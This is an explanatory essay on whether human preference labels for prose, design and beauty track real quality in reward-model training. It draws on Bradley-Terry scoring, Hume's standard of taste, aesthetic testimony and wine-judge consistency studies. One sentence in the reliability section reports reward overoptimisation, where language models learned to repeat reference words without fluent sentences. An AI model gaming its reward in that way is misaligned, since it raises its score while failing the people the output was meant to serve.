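# Human preference labels for style, design and aesthetic quality: when they track quality, and how rater expertise is shown

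## Preference labels, reward models and qualities with no answer key

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one output is better than another for the same request. AI developers collect these labels by showing a person two answers, stories or images and storing the choice. They then train a separate reward model to give any output a score that predicts those choices, and use the scores to train the model that produced the outputs or to select among its outputs. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage of training as largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

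For some requests, a developer can check a rater's label against the facts, but not when the label prefers one story's prose or one poster's layout. Good prose and good layout are hard-to-verify qualities, meaning that no test, proof or measurement directly settles whether an output has them.

### One label from start to finish

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional graphic designers to compare images from four generators. A designer first reads a brief, such as one for a flyer or a logo, on a screen with a twenty-second countdown. Two images then appear side by side, under code names that hide which generator made each. The designer can zoom in, then clicks "I prefer left" or "I prefer right", and each click makes one label. Four generators give six pairs for each brief, and the designers worked through 80 briefs for each of nine criteria, such as typography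 or colour harmony.

The label records only which image won, for which brief and on which criterion. Designers could not mark a tie, so a label looks the same whether the designer had a clear preference or none. The label also doesn't show whether the winning image was good. Lambert makes the same point about text, where the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen and both may be wrong. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but usually reduce the reply to a win or loss before training.

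From clicks like these, Zhu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the designers' choices, but they did not use it to train an image generator. The classic example of that further step is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the outputs of the resulting models. The rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, were used to train the reward model. In the final stage, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer in place of a human rater, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

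Training on preference labels worked very well by one measure. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Contractors who had supplied none of the training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But these judgments are also preference labels, from people the same company had hired for the same kind of task. Ouyang and colleagues also tested truthfulness on a benchmark of factual questions, where InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They had no evidence about style beyond the preference labels.

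Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but they depend on the labels just as much.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula that connects clicks to scores takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Statisticians use it to rate sports teams from their results. Give output A a score rA and output B a score rB. Then, on the Bradley-Terry model,

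P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 4 and 3 predict the same choices as scores of 104 and 103. No point on the scale therefore means "good". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

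Training uses the formula in reverse, to get scores from choices. For each label, the training procedure computes the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores and assigns a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the network scores A one point above B, for example, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The procedure then adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average penalty over all the labels.

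Unlike a player in a sport, an output in a reward model's training data is typically compared only once, with one other output. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Each of the 130 chatbots there had been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, and its rating was based on its own results. A reward model can score an output only through features that it shares with other outputs, whether or not the output was in the training data. A new poem gets a high score because it has features the model has learned to associate with winning poems.

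Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions about raters that leads to the formula. They assume that every output has a fixed utility, that each rater perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve. The modeller assumes this fixed utility, and nothing in the mathematics justifies calling it "quality".

A reward model can fit its labels well even if the raters have no expertise. Suppose all the labels from an excellent panel of poster critics were reversed, so that the worse poster always won. Changing the sign of every score the original model gave would produce a model that fits the reversed labels equally well, with exactly the same loss on each pair. A panel that always picked the longer story would also get a superb fit, very likely better than any panel of critics would, because length is an easy pattern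 to learn. A good fit shows that the choices follow some pattern that a single score can represent, but not that the pattern is quality.

A poor fit is more informative. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which real choices fail to fit the formula. First, a rater may prefer A to B for its colour, B to C for its lettering and C to A for its layout. No three scores can reproduce that circle, and the closest the formula can get is to score all three alike. Second, raters may differ from one another. If half a panel always prefers A and the other half always prefers B, the fitted gap between A and B is zero, as it would be if everyone had tossed a coin, and pooling the labels without the raters' names makes the two cases indistinguishable. In *TASTE*, Zhu and colleagues found no circles in any designer's choices on a brief, but only moderate agreement among the designers.

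### Questions with and without an answer key

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a unit test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the expected output. Developers can train models directly on such signals, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a rater judges a failing program to be correct, the test result shows that the rater is wrong.

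Lambert's contrasting case is a pair of short poems about a goldfish. People can say which poem is better, but there is no equivalent of a unit test to check their answer. The same is true of design. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *DesignTaste* that a poster for the same music festival could rest on photography, abstract graphics or lettering. Software can confirm that a poster contains what the brief asked for, but they argue that such a check cannot establish which of several complete posters works better as a design. Their benchmark compares generated designs with award-winning ones by having an AI model score both on five dimensions. These scores are still judgments rather than an answer key, so they also need to be validated.

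Both the arts and the sciences have some qualities that can be checked and others that can't. If someone requests a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can check the first letters but not the whole poem's quality. Mathematicians award prizes and call some proofs elegant, which a proof checker can't assess. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, define a creative domain as one in which people decide what a work is worth, instead of measuring it against criteria set in advance. By that definition, they count mathematics and programming as creative too.

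They then tried to measure how much of people's preference falls on each side. One predictor could use only what a program can check, such as the number of tests a code change repairs. A second could also use written criteria applied by an AI model, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. A third learned directly from the texts and the human choices. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the written and checkable criteria accounted for at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they accounted for between 61% and 85%. The remainder might be tacit knowledge, which people share but cannot state. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, but they call the remainder a gap and do not claim that it is tacit knowledge.

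### Who the raters are

Users also supply labels while using a product. ChatGPT has sometimes shown two answers and asked the user to choose, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. Unlike hired raters, who have to guess, users know what their request was for. But their choices don't show how competent they are or how long they looked.

Crowd workers and other contractors are paid to label large amounts of data by following written instructions. OpenAI used a screening test to choose the 40 labellers for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the model reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those labellers and the researchers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that time pressure and cultural context also affect such judgements, and that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for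 sounding confident.

Developers increasingly use credentialled professionals to rate design and prose. The designers in *TASTE* had four to ten years of experience and a record of client work. *TASTE* recruited them through Contra, a professional network that screens its members for such studies, and they earned about $90 an hour. Strictly speaking, an expert rater is someone who has shown that their judgements track quality better than other people's, which a career record or portfolio does not establish.

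Researchers can also get labels without hiring raters. Spangher and colleagues gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts that people had already made for their own purposes. Some came from gatekeepers, such as editors who accept or reject manuscripts, some from curators who pick a few winners out of a large pool, and most from ordinary readers voting online. These judges were at least doing something they cared about, but their choices also reflect circumstances unrelated to the text, such as the time of day someone posted a story.

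### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too high. A man who weighs 70 kilos steps on it three times and sees 75 each time, so the scale is consistent. His neighbour's scale has the same fault and also shows him 75, so the two scales agree on the wrong weight.

Consistency is how closely a rater repeats a judgement when shown the same item again. Agreement is how closely different raters' judgements match, usually after correcting for chance matches. Statisticians treat both as forms of reliability. Validity is whether a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. Even perfectly reliable judgements can have no validity, but random judgements cannot be valid, just as a scale that shows a random number each time cannot measure weight.

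An error that is the same for every item doesn't affect preference labels, because they record only which of two items the rater prefers. A bathroom scale that adds five kilos to every reading still shows correctly which of two people is heavier, and adding five to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Errors that affect some items more than others can make the labels wrong. A scale that added five kilos only for people in red coats would be just as consistent, and an identical scale would give the same readings, but it would rank some light people above heavier ones. A rater who consistently favors long answers has the same kind of bias.

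Raters can also consistently judge the wrong thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters told to choose the more "helpful" answer. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may give the same verdicts month after month, so checking each rater's consistency won't reveal that they are answering different questions. The problem is, if anything, worse when raters are asked to choose what is "better designed".

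Ghafouri and colleagues identify three unstated assumptions in the standard procedure: that the rater has a preference at all, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. Researchers have debated the third at length, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first two come before it, since there is no point in asking how to combine responses that may not be preferences. They are mainly concerned with moral and political judgements, and they accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. In design, almost anyone can tell a legible poster from a garbled one, but raters may have no stable preference between two competent posters, and more pairs will be like that as generators improve.

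A preference label for prose, design or beauty therefore leaves three questions open. The first is whether the raters' verdicts reflect knowledge of quality or only what they happened to like. The second is how a rater can show expertise when there is no answer key. The third is how to validate a reward model built on those verdicts, since the obvious test, comparing its scores with more labels of the same kind, would repeat any errors in the original labels. This last question matters in practice because training against a reward model can keep raising the score after the real quality has stopped improving, which is called overoptimisation. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes an early case in which researchers rewarded language models for using the same words as a reference text, and the models learned to produce the words without the fluent sentences.

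## Whether a verdict of taste can be knowledge

When a designer in *TASTE* clicks "I prefer left", they may mean that they like the left-hand poster more or that it is the better poster. The second is a verdict, a claim about the poster that can be mistaken, whereas a rater can hardly be wrong about which poster they like more. Most people easily distinguish liking something from judging it good. For example, a reader can enjoy a thriller they think is badly written, or give up on a novel they think is superb.

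Immanuel Kant illustrated the difference in 1790 with wine from the Canary Islands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains it, if one person enjoys Canary wine and another doesn't, neither thinks the other is mistaken. But someone who calls a poem beautiful expects others to agree and thinks that those who disagree have missed something. Good cooks fall somewhere in between. They know what will please a certain kind of palate, but they can't find most diners wrong, because they are predicting what most diners enjoy. A preference label can also record this kind of prediction. A designer may pick the poster that the client's customers will probably like, without liking it or thinking it the better design.

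The stored label looks the same in all three cases. In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, the critic Kyle Chayka describes a newspaper poll in which readers compared passages from well-known literature with passages by AI and chose the style they preferred. Nearly half preferred the AI passages. This could mean that AI now writes as well as Hilary Mantel or, as Chayka suspects, that life online has damaged people's ability to exercise taste at all. The poll can't show which, because it recorded only what readers liked.

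Some raters may not believe that a verdict of taste can be correct. In 2012 the experimental philosophers Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain asked people whether judgements of beauty can be correct, and took the answers as evidence against Kant's account. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a questionnaire measures people's theories about their judgements, which often differ from how they judge. Someone who says that taste is relative will still argue about a film. That seems right about films, but it is less reassuring about labelling, where nobody argues back and a rater who thinks there is no right answer has good reason to choose whatever is pleasant.

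### An argument in four premises

The case that a rater's verdicts amount to knowledge of quality needs four premises:

1. There is something to be right about, at least for a given purpose and audience.
2. The rater responds to it, so that a difference in quality makes a difference to the verdict.
3. The quality itself causes the response, rather than some other feature that usually comes with it.
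4. Other people can tell that all this is so.

A rater could know quality without the last premise, since people can know things they can't prove. But a developer who has ten excellent judges in a pool of a thousand, and no way to find them, can't use what those ten know.

### Whether there is anything to be right about

The classic text on this question is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), an essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume begins by making as strong a case as he can for the view that taste is subjective. On this view, an opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside the mind, so only one of a thousand different opinions can be true, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem are all correct. Looking for the poem's real beauty is then as pointless as asking whether a food is really sweet when it tastes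 sweet to one person and bitter to another.

Hume then observes that people accept the equality of tastes only when two works are close in merit. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as foolish as someone who said that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. If Hume is right, subjectivism is most plausible for pairs of competent outputs.

The argument from how people talk shows only that people treat some judgements of taste as mistaken, and they could be wrong to do so. Error theorists hold that they are, because all claims about beauty are false, including the ones everybody makes. Hume's other example of an absurd comparison was ranking John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. Hume thought Addison obviously superior, but few critics would now find it absurd to rank Bunyan as high.

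Realists hold that beauty is a property of the work and that the pleasure people take in it can be accurate or inaccurate, much as eyesight can. This explains how people can be wrong about beauty and how some can be experts, but realists still have to say what the property is. Hume takes a middle position, holding that beauty exists only in the mind but that some qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce the feeling of it. Attentive people in good condition will tend to have that feeling. He compares this to colour, where an object's true colour is the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* points out, this means that even the worst critic says nothing strictly false, though some critics are better placed to respond.

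A more modest view is that quality is relative to a purpose and an audience. Hume also accepts much of this. In his account, a speech addresses a particular audience, and a critic from another country has to imagine being part of it before judging the speech. Every work also has a purpose, and is better or worse depending on how well it serves that purpose. For much commercial design and everyday prose, the argument's opening premise requires nothing more. A lost-dog poster is bad if nobody can read the phone number from the pavement, whatever anyone feels on looking at it.

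In other cases, purpose does less to settle which version is better. Two lost-dog posters may be equally legible, and one may still look better. According to Hume, the purpose of a lyric poem is to please, which leaves open whom it should please. Hume also concedes that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader likes concise prose and another likes ornament, and no standard decides between them. When two good stories differ mainly in this way, a label on the pair reflects the rater's temperament, and a model trained on labels from twenty-year-olds would learn the tastes of that age.

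### Hume's true judges and the key in the hogshead

Even if verdicts of taste can be right or wrong, Hume thinks few people judge reliably, and he gives five marks of those who do. A true judge has delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. The judge also has practice in the particular art and looks at each work more than once, because a first look comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides how the parts relate. The judge has compared works of different quality, because even the crudest painting has some bright colour, which will impress anyone who has never seen better. The judge must also be free of prejudice, including friendship or rivalry with the author, and have the good sense to see what the work is for and whether its parts serve that end.

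Celine Nguyen's essay *Why We Like Things* (*Asterisk*, August 2026) gives a modern example of practice and comparison. As a teenager, Nguyen spent hours scrolling through Swiss exhibition posters, Japanese fashion magazines and agency websites. Years later, when Nguyen was a working designer and needed a typeface for long reading, suitable ones came to mind at once. A rater without that background can pick the better of two posters without realizing that both are poor.

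Hume explains delicacy by retelling a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgement in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted a large cask of wine that was supposed to be excellent. Both thought it good, except that one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughed at them, but when the cask was emptied, an old key on a leather thong was lying at the bottom.

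The key shows only that the kinsmen could detect small traces of leather and iron. It doesn't show that the wine was good, which was the main part of their verdict, or that a hint of leather makes a wine worse, which would need separate evidence about what drinkers enjoy. The kinsmen also named different flaws, so anyone scoring their comments for agreement would have given them a low score, although each was right about part of what was in the cask.

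The key could confirm the men's judgements only because they had given reasons, rather than just clicking "good". A preference label leaves out the reasons, which are the easiest part of an expert's judgement to test.

Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had ever emptied the cask, though the bystanders would have been harder to convince. Like those bystanders, developers usually have to judge whether a rater has good taste without such proof.

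### What could serve as the key for prose or layout

Hume himself proposes a set of general rules, drawn from works that have pleased people widely. We can win over a bad critic by showing a principle at work in an example the critic already admires, and then showing that it also applies to the disputed case. Suppose a designer says a flyer looks restless, and measuring shows that its three blocks of text start at three slightly different distances from the edge. The designer had noticed something real, and a client who prefers tidy margins elsewhere may now see it too.

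But the ruler shows only that the margins differ. To conclude that the flyer is worse, the client also needs the rule that uneven margins spoil a page, and rules like this have exceptions. Hume's example is the Italian poet Ariosto, who pleased readers even though he mixed comic and serious styles and interrupted his own stories. Hume thought Ariosto's force and clarity outweighed these faults, but accepted that if the supposed faults themselves gave pleasure, they would not be faults and the rules against them would be wrong.

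An experimenter can also create a comparison with a right answer by damaging a good page in one known place, for example by moving a heading closer to the wrong paragraph or replacing an exact verb with a vague one. Raters then choose the better version without being told what changed. This is a fair test of delicacy of taste, provided that everyone accepts the change as damage. It is much weaker evidence of how well raters compare two undamaged pages by different people, which is the kind of comparison most preference labels record.

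A work's function can also provide a way to check a verdict of taste. If a designer judges one set of signs clearer than another, festival organisers can put up both and count how many people go to the wrong gate with each. For works with no practical function, Hume relied on whether they continued to please people over time. Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, despite all the changes in religion, government and fashion. That test is too slow for a developer who needs a verdict on a flyer.

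Each of these tests covers only part of a verdict. None confirms a judgment of a poem's or poster's overall quality the way emptying the cask confirmed the taste of leather, so the case for a rater's expertise has to combine several of them.

### Responding to quality or to something that comes with it

A rater can pick the better poster nine times out of ten and still be responding to something other than quality. If the good posters in a collection usually have more white space, a rater who just likes white space will do well on it. That preference becomes misleading when a bad poster has plenty of white space, and a generator in training is very likely to produce such posters.

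Hume saw several ways in which pleasure can mislead a reader. Florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. Ariosto's readers enjoyed a poem that had both forceful writing and an interrupted story, and they couldn't tell from their pleasure alone which of the two had caused it. In Hume's broader theory of the mind, this difficulty is general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his aesthetics, Hume thought that feelings carry no information about their causes and that people easily attach them to the wrong object, so a good critic works out which features produced the pleasure before giving a verdict.

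A preference label records only that Ariosto won, so the reward model must infer from other comparisons whether to credit the clarity or the interruptions. If the two nearly always occur together in the data, it can't separate their effects.

Asking raters for their reasons is only partly helpful. The philosopher Jon Robson argues that people are poor judges of where their own aesthetic opinions come from, and that they get more of those opinions from other people than they think. The *Acquaintance Principle* entry in the International Lexicon of Aesthetics also mentions sociological evidence that other people's verdicts on art strongly influence our own.

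### Taste as a mark of class

The most damaging alternative explanation for the response comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. His *Distinction*, a study of taste in twentieth-century France, argues that social class determines what people like. On this view, cultivating taste means becoming fluent in the styles and codes of the elite, and this fluency is a kind of capital that people can use to rise socially. If so, a designer's preference for a sparse poster over a busy one reflects where they studied.

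Nguyen worked at a technology start-up where the chief executive urged the staff to watch French New Wave films, and colleagues trusted the senior designers, who wore Issey Miyake, for their taste as much as for their work ethic. Nguyen doesn't present this as a case of status being mistaken for taste, but neither the films nor the clothes are evidence that someone can lay out a page. Hume's confidence that Addison was a better writer than Bunyan may also partly reflect their social standing, since Addison went to Oxford and became a secretary of state, while Bunyan was a tinker.

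Nguyen finds Bourdieu's theory "oppressively jaded" and objects that it hides the personal side of taste, such as a liking for cardamom pastries that began with a former girlfriend. The literary scholar Joshua Landy makes a similar objection to René Girard's view that people desire things because others do. Landy argues that other people disagree too much to make our choices for us. These replies show that class and imitation don't explain everything about taste, but they do little to show that the rest is knowledge of quality, because a liking with a personal history is still only a liking.

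A better reply is that class could matter in two ways, and only the second undermines the verdict. First, class may affect who gets trained. Children from rich families are more likely to learn the violin, but those who learn it can correctly hear that a note is flat. Second, class may be what raters respond to, as when they favour a typeface because expensive magazines use it. Hiding the maker's name, as *TASTE* did with its generators, removes some social signals, but not those that are part of the style itself. To test for those, a researcher would have to compare judges of different backgrounds, or find a purpose that the expensive-looking design serves worse.

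### The circularity objection

Hume asks of true judges, "By what marks are they to be known?" and "How distinguish them from pretenders?" The technology industry has recently made this question more important but has done little to answer it. Nguyen quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calling taste "a new core skill", and the music producer Rick Rubin, who claims no technical ability and says that people pay for "the confidence I have in my taste". Confidence isn't one of Hume's marks, and it doesn't distinguish true judges from pretenders, who are often confident too.

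An old objection is that Hume can't answer the question either, because his account is circular. It defines good works as the ones true judges admire, and true judges as the people who admire good works. Without some other test, any clique could declare its own members true judges. A developer can easily fall into the same circle by hiring raters who agree with its staff about sample designs, then citing those raters' labels as evidence that its model designs well, when they show only that the model's designs suit the staff.

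Hume replies that whether someone has the five marks is a question of fact. An employer can find out how many years a person has practised and which works they have seen without asking which ones they admire. In 1967 the philosopher Peter Kivy argued that this only replaces the circle with a regress. Someone has to decide whether a judge has made the right comparisons and has enough delicacy, and those decisions also require taste.

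Kivy's objection is much stronger against some of the marks than others. A researcher needs no taste to count a rater's years of practice, and can test delicacy by planting a flaw and limit prejudice by hiding names. Hume also expected poor taste to be more capricious than good taste, and a researcher can check whether a rater gives the same answer twice without knowing which poster is better. Good sense, and having made the right comparisons, are harder to establish without already trusting somebody's judgement.

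Other philosophers break the circle by identifying good works first and using them to find good judges. If the test of time identifies masterpieces, a judge who fully appreciates them has met a standard that no living clique set, and can go on to judge new work. But works also survive for reasons other than quality, such as the influence of schools and publishers, and masterpieces may be of little use in selecting judges of phone menus.

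Some scholars avoid these problems by reading Hume's true judges as ideal critics, who are flawless and always agree. That may serve as a definition of good taste, but developers can't hire ideal critics as raters.

### Why anyone should care what true judges enjoy

Even if a developer found true judges, they would still face what Jerrold Levinson, in a 2002 article, called the real problem with Hume's standard. Suppose a man enjoys pulp thrillers, while true judges enjoy Virgil. He fully accepts that the judges have delicacy and practice. If he is happy with what he enjoys, why should what they enjoy matter to him?

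Levinson answers that masterpieces, which go on pleasing people across centuries and cultures, have shown an unusual power to give rewarding experiences. People who can fully appreciate them are therefore good guides to what else has that power, and the man with the thrillers has some reason to think he is missing something. The blogger mjzenz makes a similar point in *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, arguing that people want a standard of taste so they can predict which works will bring them the most pleasure.

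This argument works for readers who are willing to learn. It works less well for an AI company's customers, most of whom want something like a flyer quickly and don't plan to educate their taste. If they will never come to enjoy what the judges enjoy, the judges' enjoyment doesn't predict theirs. Customers have a different reason to care about expert judgment, because they want the flyer to affect other people, and an experienced designer may know better than they do which flyer will attract more people. That is a reason to hire people who predict audiences well, and they may not be the people with the finest taste.

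In a later article, Levinson raised the problem that people who try to become ideal critics may lose part of their personality by giving up the judgements they hold most dear. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, argues that Levinson's solutions fail and that the problem may not be genuine. That last point may hold for a single reader, but a reward model applies one panel's taste to millions of people at once. Nguyen observes that when a style becomes dominant, a backlash usually follows. The writer Ian Leslie (2026), in *Notes on Acquired Taste*, worries that because AI "models what we like", it is hard to see how taste could change. Even if a panel's labels are excellent when the panel gives them, they may not remain so.

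### Whether a developer can take a rater's word

A developer who trains a model on 30,000 labels hasn't looked at most of the outputs and may not be able to judge them well, so the developer relies on the raters' word. Philosophers call this reliance on testimony, and they have long debated whether we can learn that something is beautiful this way. Kant argued that if someone doesn't find a poem beautiful, praise from a hundred people doesn't prove that it is. Under Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, from 1980, judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can hardly be passed from one person to another.

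The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), by Jon Robson and Rebecca Wallbank, concentrates on pure testimony, in which a speaker says that a thing is beautiful and gives no reasons. A preference label is a very pure case of such testimony. Optimists hold that a listener can properly form an aesthetic judgement on this basis, and pessimists deny it. Some pessimists think that testimony can't transmit aesthetic knowledge, while others think that it can but that using it breaks some further rule. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, for example, compares deferring to others about art with taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon, because the point of the activity is to do the judging oneself.

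A developer aims to produce good posters, and it doesn't matter whether anyone at the company has had a valuable experience of looking at them. So objections about autonomy, or about appreciating art for oneself, have little force here.

The claim that testimony can't transmit the knowledge is more serious. One argument for it is that nobody can understand what "this is beautiful" means for a work without experiencing that work's particular beauty. Malcolm Budd answered that a person can understand and believe that a door is green without having seen its exact shade. In the same way, a developer who knows roughly what good layout is can believe that the left-hand poster has the better layout.

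Everyday behaviour also supports the optimists. People spend money and time on films because a friend praised them, and they accept reports that lost works were beautiful. However, friends usually give reasons, and a recommendation can justify seeing a film without providing knowledge that it is good. *My Delicate Taste*, a recent defence of optimism, concludes that none of the pessimists' arguments succeeds, but grants that optimists need to explain why the pessimists' intuitions are appealing.

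The remaining doubts are practical. Aaron Meskin argues that testimony about art is less reliable than testimony about ordinary facts, because snobbery makes some people insincere and many lack the education to judge. Wallbank thinks the deeper problem is that nobody knows how reliable it is. If a critic praises ten films and a viewer then enjoys all ten, the viewer has learned that their tastes match, but both could have poor taste. Similarly, a developer who spot-checks labels and finds them sensible has learned only that the raters' taste matches the developer's own.

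Robert Hopkins objected that this line of thought would also count against people's own judgments, since they can't easily verify their own taste either. He is probably right, but then the developer's taste needs checking along with the raters'. On this view, people can in principle gain knowledge about beauty from testimony, and whether a given set of labels provides it depends on the raters' track record.

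A reward model also goes a step beyond testimony, because it infers scores for outputs that no rater has seen. Kant rejected such inferences as well, and Frank Sibley argued in the twentieth century that no set of plain features, such as line lengths or colours, guarantees an aesthetic quality like grace. A network doesn't need a rule that anyone could state, so Sibley's argument doesn't rule out reward models, but it is a reason to expect surprising scores when outputs differ from the labelled data.

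### Measurement, vote or market survey

Suppose ten raters compare two posters and seven choose the ornate one. If their labels measure quality, at least three raters are wrong, and possibly seven. The developer should then find out which raters judge better and give their labels more weight. Following the majority would be a mistake if the three were the experts.

If the labels are votes, no rater has made an error. The ornate poster wins because the raters were entitled to decide, and we can only dispute who should have had a vote.

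If the labels are a market survey, they are evidence about people, and they suggest that about 70% of some larger population would choose the ornate poster. With only ten respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and this range assumes the ten are a random sample of the right population. Ten professional designers are not a random sample of the people who will walk past the poster.

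*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) draws related distinctions for preference training in general. Raters may supply evidence about some fact, which covers both measurements and surveys. They may have authority as representatives of the wider public, as voters do. Or they may extend the developer's preferences to cases its staff have no time to decide, in which case a label is correct if the staff would have chosen the same output. The paper warns that when developers are unclear about which role their raters have, it is hard to tell whether the training process is well designed.

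The positions on taste lead to different answers:

| Position | What a preference label is | Whose labels to collect | What a split panel means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | A measurement of a property of the output | People with a record of detecting that property | Somebody is wrong |
| Hume's view | A measurement, if the rater is a true judge | Practised and unprejudiced judges | Some raters have a defect, or the difference is blameless |
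| Relativism to an audience | A market survey, or an expert's forecast of one | Members of the audience, or people who predict it well | There may be two audiences |
| Subjectivism | A vote | Whoever ought to have a say | People differ and nobody is wrong |
| Bourdieu's view | A survey of what one social class admires | People from several classes, to expose the differences | The raters have different backgrounds |

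A developer can use different rows for different aspects of the same design. For a flyer, the developer can measure whether people can read the date and survey teenagers to learn whether the colours appeal to them. The choice between a plain and an ornate border may be a blameless difference that the customer should settle. A label that records only which flyer raters preferred combines all three judgments.

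## Consistency and discrimination in a single rater

A preference label is of little use, whether as a measurement, a vote or a forecast, if the same rater would have chosen the other design an hour later. The simplest way to test a rater's consistency is to show some items twice, which requires no answer key or second rater.

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn set out necessary conditions for expert judgement in 1974. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that Einhorn and later researchers required experts, at a minimum, to judge similar cases similarly (consistency) and different cases differently. Discrimination is how much a rater's judgements differ between different items. Experts need both, because someone who gives every poster seven out of ten is perfectly consistent but no help in choosing a poster.

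A rater who can't repeat a judgement has shown no expertise in it. Suppose a designer compares two posters for the same brief and judges the first better on Monday and the second better on Thursday. At least one verdict is wrong, and a developer who collected only one couldn't tell whether it was wrong.

Trained professionals are often inconsistent in this way. Mellers and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which 27 general practitioners read 45 case descriptions and estimated each patient's probability of heart failure. Five of the cases appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for a repeated case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

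### Hodgson's wine judges

Wine competitions have tested consistency more thoroughly than most fields of taste. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers the 65 to 70 judges who served each year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight (a series judged in one session) of 30 wines, with three glasses from the same bottle hidden among them.

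About 10% of the judges scored the identical glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one glass a bronze and another a gold. The other 80% also gave varying scores, but within a narrower range, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2009).

Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If the same is true of design, raters are more consistent when they reject a bad poster than when they rank two good ones.

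Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, and concluded that only about half the panels gave awards based solely on wine quality. This method can show that awards depended on which wine was in the glass, but not whether the judges were rewarding its quality or some other trait, such as sweetness or strength.

One objection to the study is that two glasses from one bottle don't always taste the same. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, points out that the previous wine, a tired palate, the temperature and how long the wine has been exposed to air can all change how it tastes. The Fair's judges sometimes tasted 150 wines or more in a day, and after Hodgson's results the organisers planned to cut this to as few as 75. The working conditions therefore probably caused some of the inconsistency.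 A digital poster is the same image on the second viewing, but its rater can still be tired or thinking about the previous poster.

The organisers also began using the data to drop judges who were inconsistent year after year. In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested a weighted kappa of 0.7 as a pass mark. Weighted kappa is 1 when a judge repeats every score exactly and 0 when the scores match no better than chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges reached 0.7, both at the Fair and in a separate Australian study.

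A pass mark also has to allow for luck. If a judge picked at random among no award, bronze, silver and gold, three glasses of the same wine would get the same award one time in 16, and awards within one level of each other about one time in three. Hodgson and Cao (2013) calculated such probabilities for several definitions of "similar" awards in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, and applied the resulting test to judges at a major competition. Few passed, and many who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry. A long career is therefore poor evidence even of consistency, which is the easiest part of expertise to demonstrate.

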